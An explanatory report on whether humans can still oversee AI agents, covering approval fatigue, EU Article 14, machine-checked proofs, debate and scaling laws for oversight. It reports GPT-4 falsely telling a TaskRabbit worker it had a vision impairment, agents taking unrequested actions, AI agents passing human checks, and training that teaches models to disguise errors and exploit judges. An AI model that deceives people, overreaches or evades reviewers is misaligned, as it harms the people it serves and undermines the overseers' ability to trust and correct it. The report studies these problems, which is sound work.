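A face-to-face confirmation relies on controlled conditions. A colleague who knows the manager walks into the office and asks who the supplier is, why the account number changed and how the manager checked it. This confirms that the manager is present and is the right person. As in an oral exam, the answers are also evidence of attention and some understanding. An answer such as "the agent said it was fine" is useful too, because it shows that the manager relied on the agent. Better models don't directly weaken any of this, though the manager could still repeat an explanation that an AI wrote. A video call is weaker because the colleague has to tell a real face from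 a generated one.

This method takes two people and perhaps ten minutes, so a firm can use it for a few large transfers but not for every invoice. The colleague also has to record the result, probably by signing with a key. The bank receives only that signature, so it has to trust that the conversation took place.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then provided the results, according to OpenAI's description as quoted by Vice.

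The model had more help than that description suggests. ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran the test and gives a fuller account in *The TaskRabbit example*. ARC Evals told GPT-4 in the prompt that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human. A researcher operated the browser for it. When GPT-4 proposed handing a puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker could solve it. The worker answered two puzzles, but the second expired before GPT-4 could enter the answer, and the researcher stopped there.

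The episode therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 could have planned or finished the job alone. It also doesn't show a machine solving a CAPTCHA, since a human read the pictures that GPT-4 couldn't. But GPT-4 came up with the false excuse itself, and the excuse worked on a person who had become suspicious. The episode also shows that a human's presence means little by itself. A real human looked carefully at each puzzle but wasn't the one trying to log in and didn't know who was.

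### ChatGPT's agent and the checkbox

In July 2025, a Reddit user shared an example of ChatGPT's agent, which can operate a web browser, ticking a box marked "Verify you are human". According to Tom's Hardware, the agent described the click as necessary "to prove I'm not a bot". The box was part of Turnstile, a service from the internet company Cloudflare.

A program can easily click a box. Turnstile judges the visitor's browser and behaviour in the background, so the episode doesn't show whether the agent could have solved a picture puzzle. It also doesn't show that the agent disguised itself. Willison found the following month that the agent's requests to websites carried a cryptographic signature naming chatgpt.com, which would let a site recognise it. It is unclear whether Cloudflare recognised the agent and let it through on purpose. OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA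 Raises Security Concerns* (2025) lists the episode as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm.

The episode shows that a ticked box is not evidence of a human, regardless of its label. In a similar, later case reported by Live Science, Ng Chong of the United Nations University built a tool in 2026 that sometimes passed Google's version of the checkbox without having to solve a picture grid.

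### How often people say yes

Even when a human certainly approved a request, they may not have paid attention to it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, leads people to accept requests because the agent is usually right. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term to describe users of Claude Code, its coding agent, who accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

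A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad, so these rates don't prove that people were careless. A better test is to include a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

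Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because even fresh testers missed about five commands in six. They may have trusted the agent, not understood the command, or cared less than usual because the code wasn't theirs and nothing could go wrong with it.

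Anthropic used the study to promote an automated checker, which blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The human testers caught only six that the checker missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the survey's respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

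People do better in some settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven, compared with 94% of the actions the task required, so they often recognized when the agent was overreaching. But 35% let it read recent bank transactions it didn't need.

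Yan's participants reviewed only 18 requests, all in plain language, which may be why they refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. The unwanted actions were also different in kind. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have thought it was a good idea. An approval record doesn't show whether someone welcomed an extra action or didn't notice that it was extra.

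### Approving without understanding

Some approval requests don't give even an attentive person enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some reports involved both. The uninformative requests typically showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could do almost anything. Because the study collected only reports of trouble, it can't show how often such approvals end well.

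People may also overestimate how much they understand. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

The timing of an approval seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject 3% of its requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it submits before starting work. Plans are written to be read, and there are far fewer of them than action requests. The comparison is imperfect because people often reject plans as a matter of taste. Counting approvals can also miss other kinds of supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual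 steps but interrupted the agent more often. An interruption is stronger evidence of attention than an approval, since people rarely interrupt by habit.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rule would cover a system that decides who gets a loan, but probably not a firm's invoice agent.

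The text of the rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
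- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Most of this concerns attention and understanding, which are the hardest things to establish from an approval. The article covers what providers should do to make good oversight possible, but not how anyone would demonstrate that an overseer was attentive on a given day. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated.

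Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum if a legislature considers the rule disproportionate.

Adding a second reviewer helps, but two inattentive reviewers would still miss most bad requests. If each caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%. Under the same assumption, two reviewers who each caught 80% would together catch 96%. The real figures could be lower if each reviewer relies on the other to check carefully.

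These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

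### Keys, permissions and logs

One reply is that oversight doesn't need anything that only humans can do. Banks have long checked that the right key signed an order, limited what each account holder may do, and kept a record, without asking customers to prove that they are human. A firm could similarly let its invoice agent pay known suppliers up to €1,000 by itself, require the manager's key for every larger payment or new account number, and record each decision in a log that the agent can't alter.

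Like the key alone, this arrangement shouldn't weaken simply because models improve. It also makes it possible to ask agents to identify themselves instead of asking humans to prove they aren't agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a system in which agents cryptographically sign their requests to websites, much as ChatGPT's agent already did. A valid signature shows which service an agent comes from, but an unsigned request could come from either a person or an agent that doesn't sign.

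Permissions also work when nobody is paying attention. If the agent can't send more than €1,000 without a key, a distracted manager never receives a €40,000 request to approve by mistake. But somebody has to be willing to decide in advance what the agent may do. One group in Yan's study could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent made a request. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up.

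Experienced users of coding agents often approve actions in advance. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and Anthropic reports that many of these rules are broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. In these cases a log would correctly show that the user had authorised the agent's actions, though the user never considered most of them.

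Keys, permissions and logs show who had authority and whether they used it, but not that they exercised judgement. A log can sometimes show that they didn't. A manager who approved forty transfers in one minute, for example, can't have checked each one. But a five-minute gap before an approval doesn't prove that the manager checked the transfer, since they could have spent it calling the supplier or taking a break.

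An organisation can get better evidence of attention by planting harmless test requests among the real ones, as Anthropic's study did, and counting how many each reviewer refuses. The count reflects a reviewer's general habits, so it can't show that they paid attention to any single approval. It also becomes less useful if reviewers learn to recognise the tests. Evidence of understanding is harder to collect, because a reviewer can ask a model to write the reasons for an approval. The firm would have to question the reviewer in person, and the questioner would need to know enough about the transfer to recognise a bad answer.

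## Can humans still verify work that they could not do themselves?

People can usually judge an explanation of routine work, such as a bank transfer, but this gets harder when an AI system has done work they could not do themselves. In September 2026, mathematicians gained confidence in an AI-written proof on a question that had been open for roughly 90 years, because a computer had checked every step. No such checker exists for research papers or policy advice, so people still have to judge them. In experiments so far, AI assistance has improved that judgement only modestly.

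### The argument from easier checking

Many plans for overseeing AI assume that checking work is easier than doing it. If so, people could keep supervising AI systems that are better than they are. The argument needs three premises:

- Checking the work takes much less skill than doing it.
- The checker knows what the work is supposed to achieve.
- The AI hasn't learned to produce work that only looks right.

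A factored number satisfies all three. If an AI reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check, and persuasive writing can't change the product. The same check works for numbers with hundreds of digits, though a reviewer would want a computer to do the multiplication.

Testing can verify a long program only in part. A reviewer can run it on a thousand files, and it may still fail on the next one. Checking a program can even be harder than writing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. If a program is too complicated to check, a reviewer can reject it and ask for a simpler one, though a simpler one may not exist.

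Programmers can also describe in a formal language what a program should do, and then prove that it does so. Ten AI agents used this method to build and verify a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. *Who watches the watchers* describes a search that found two bugs in it, both outside what the proofs covered. One came from a requirement that nobody had written down, and the other from the underlying software that runs such programs.

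A policy recommendation may satisfy none of the premises. Suppose an AI advises a city to charge drivers who enter the centre. A reviewer can check the arithmetic and the cited studies, but the advice also depends on effects that will take years to appear and on how to weigh shorter journeys against the cost to poorer drivers. Joe Carlsmith sees a similar problem in AI safety research. He argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than work with a measurable result, because people can do little more to check it than think about it.

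### Machine-checked mathematics

The strongest case that checking a proof is easier than finding one comes from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that it can, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

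Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run this check, so nobody has to trust OpenAI about the mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, the check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

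According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody meant. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives the example of an AI carelessly translating "3/2 = 1.5". Lean may treat the numbers as whole numbers and round the division down, so the statement becomes "3/2 = 1", which Lean will accept as proved.

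People can also misread a correct statement. Proving any one of four statements resolves the official Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's system proved the two known as C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A reader who thought the proof also covered a fluid with no outside force would be wrong, even though every step is valid. Another AI result solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for about 30 years, but a commenter in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive pointed out that Erdős had posed two versions and the AI had solved the easier one.

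The Lean Language Reference treats any AI proof that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, and recommends a stricter procedure for it:

1. A person writes a file that contains the statement and its definitions, but no proof.
2. The AI submits a file with the same statement and a proof.
3. A tool called comparator checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use. It also checks that the proof relies only on permitted assumptions and that several independently written kernels accept it.

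This still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator works, that no bug affects all the kernels at once, and that the person wrote the right statement. But the person doesn't have to read the proof. *Lean Atlas* includes a tool that picks out the definitions that can change what a theorem means and leaves out those that matter only to its proof, so the person's work needn't grow with the length of the proof.

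People's share of the checking still takes skill. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and rewriting the rest until a person found counterexamples. Those gaps were at least a sign of a problem, but a true statement that isn't the intended one can have a complete proof, leaving no such sign.

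Outside mathematics, it is often hard to write the formal statement at all. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the formal description many times before it matched what they wanted. For the city's traffic charge, nobody knows how to state "this is good advice" formally.

### Research that a computer can't check

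In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model meets unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

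They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering but drew conclusions that their experiments didn't support. One tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would.

The reviewers caught this after spending months on the same questions. Their verdicts therefore show that experts can judge work they could have done, but provide little evidence about work they could not have done. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

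Ordinary peer review is much less reliable, even for research by humans. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Even a short answer can be hard to check. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam from questions that leading models had failed, each with a reference answer. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in the public set. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models made eight attempts at each question, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Two further teams then independently proposed repairs for the flawed questions.

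| Result of the audit | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many of the repaired questions had a correct answer and needed only a better explanation or clearer notation. GPT-5.2's scores give a rough idea of how many had more serious flaws. Its score rose by 38 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed, but by only 10 points on all the text questions. If its score on the other text questions stayed the same, about 26% of the text questions had their wording or answer changed. The organisers' figure of 15.4% counts only disputed answers, not changes to the wording.

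The audit has its own weaknesses. It may have favoured the answers that models tend to give, because models helped to find the errors. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes two of the models they tested.

The 689 uncertain questions are the most relevant to oversight. Experts had the question, the proposed answer and usually an explanation, but still couldn't tell whether the answer was right. In some cases, this was because the auditors had no specialist in the right field. Among the questions that failed the first check, the auditors could nearly always decide whether a mathematics answer was right, but about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities remained uncertain.

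### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for mistakes in another model's work:

1. One model produces an answer.
2. A second model, or a fresh copy of the first, lists possible errors and says where they are.
3. A person checks the listed errors and decides whether to accept the answer.

A person can check a specific complaint from an AI critic, such as "the figure on page 12 doesn't match the table it cites", more easily than they can search a 50-page report for anything wrong, but they may still miss errors that the critic leaves out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models become better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. Critics will therefore keep up only if their skill grows at least as fast as the difficulty of criticising the work.

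Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that had AI critics. The critics raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of improving the research. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own critic never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a critic that rejected everything would have done just as well.

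### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers:

1. The overseer gives each copy one of two possible answers to defend.
2. Both copies present their case, read the other's and reply, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A judge who knows less than they do picks the answer that seems right.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives a reward.

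Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. In experiments before 2025, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without this advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They collected 507 judgments from non-experts about ten little-known topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which might be defending the wrong answer. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

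| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped people, but mostly by undoing false beliefs. The percentages for individuals are consistent with 53 right answers out of 92, or about 58%, with a margin of error of about ten points. Judges may therefore have done little better after the debate than the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 did better and were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgments.

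The AI judges had less room to improve because they already knew most of the answers, but Gemma-3-4B got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was close to statistically significant. An earlier paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a better result for AI judges. People who read debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. It is therefore unclear whether AI could replace the human judge.

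Training with debate has had mixed results too. Carro and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less cheating on the reward than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

### Training a strong model on weaker supervision

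Critics and debates help someone judge one answer at a time. Weak-to-strong training instead tries to produce a model whose answers are more reliable than its supervisor's:

1. A weak supervisor labels many examples, with some mistakes.
2. A strong model trains on those labels.
3. Researchers test the strong model on questions whose true answers they know, to see whether it beats its supervisor.

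*Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the method to Burns and colleagues, who have a small model supervise a stronger one as a stand-in for a human supervising a more capable AI. They found that strong models usually did better than their supervisors, but worse than they would have with correct labels.

Training a strong model on a supervisor's imperfect labels can work because the model may already be able to do the task and need the labels only to learn which task people want. Suppose a supervisor labels 80% of film reviews correctly as positive or negative. If the mistakes are random, the strong model can learn the general rule and ignore many of them. If the supervisor always labels sarcastic reviews as positive, the strong model may learn to do the same.

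AI agents have begun to improve the method. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues in which agents did better than human researchers in a limited comparison. But the agents could measure their progress because the questions had known answers. When people can't work out the answers, they can't carry out the third step, so they have to trust that the method still works.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

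Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. AI models played both roles. Each model got a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

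The overseer has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal. The chance falls to 24% if the overseer is 200 points behind, and to 9% if it is 400 points behind.

A gap in general ability doesn't always produce the same gap in these ratings. In a game where one model hides malicious code in a program, more capable models improved faster at attacking than at detecting, mainly because more of their attacks worked at all, not because the attacks were harder to spot. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

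Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to hold, so five links that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 59% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
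| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-play | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. Even the figure for debate isn't reassuring, since a judge guessing between two sides in a single debate would be right half the time.

These numbers don't predict how well human overseers will do. The malicious code was simpler than a real attack and often obvious to people, and role-playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping. The debate figure assumes the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

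### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose 10% of an AI's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer accepts 40 of the 100 wrong ones and 855 of the 900 right ones. Of the 895 accepted outputs, 40 are wrong, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to about 4.5%.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the reviewer catches fewer errors:

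| Wrong outputs that the reviewer catches | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 13.6% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 10.0% |

Among Anthropic's testers, 13.6% refused a dangerous command. At 5%, the reviewer rejects right and wrong work equally often, so the review achieves nothing.

A reviewer's detection rate can fall because the work gets harder to check or because the reviewer gets careless. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often a person carries out the check wrongly. If a check passes 30% of false claims even when done correctly, and a reviewer does 15% of checks wrongly and misses the error each time, the reviewer catches 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60%, of false claims.

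Allowing repeated attempts increases the share of accepted work that is wrong. Suppose the wrong outputs come from the 10% of tasks that the AI can't do, and it can submit up to five different answers to each task until the reviewer accepts one. If each wrong answer has an independent 40% chance of passing, the reviewer will eventually accept one for 92% of those tasks (1 − 0.6⁵). Nearly all the other tasks end with a right answer, so about 9.3% of the accepted work is wrong.

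Training an AI to please the reviewer can have a similar effect while making the AI look better. The reviewer originally catches 60 of the 100 wrong outputs in every 1,000. Suppose training corrects 30 of those 60 and teaches the AI to disguise the other 30. Only 70 outputs are now wrong, but the reviewer catches none of them. The share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 4.5% to 7.3%. The reviewer now rejects fewer than 5% of all outputs, down from 10.5%, and might conclude that the AI has become much more reliable.

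### Hopes and doubts

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. He wants to build prototypes of assisted checking, such as AI critics, and measure how well they work. The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives his claim some support, since a thorough review took days while the original research took months. But the reviewers had done that research themselves, and they won't have this advantage when an AI goes beyond what they know.

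Carlsmith is hopeful about research with measurable results. He argues that AI could do much of this work and use it to test and improve ways of checking conceptual research. The plan is reasonable if methods that work on measurable research also work on conceptual research, but that is hard to test for the same reason that conceptual research is hard to check.

Sceptics doubt that checking work is generally easier than doing it. A non-expert may not know which questions to ask, and describing exactly what a program should do can be as hard as writing it. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) raise a more specific worry about debate, arguing on theoretical grounds that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors, though a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues' experiments give some support to the idea of a diverse jury.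 Panels of seven AI judges discussed each debate before giving a final answer. The discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were drawn from a pool of five models, but did not help when all seven were copies of the same model.
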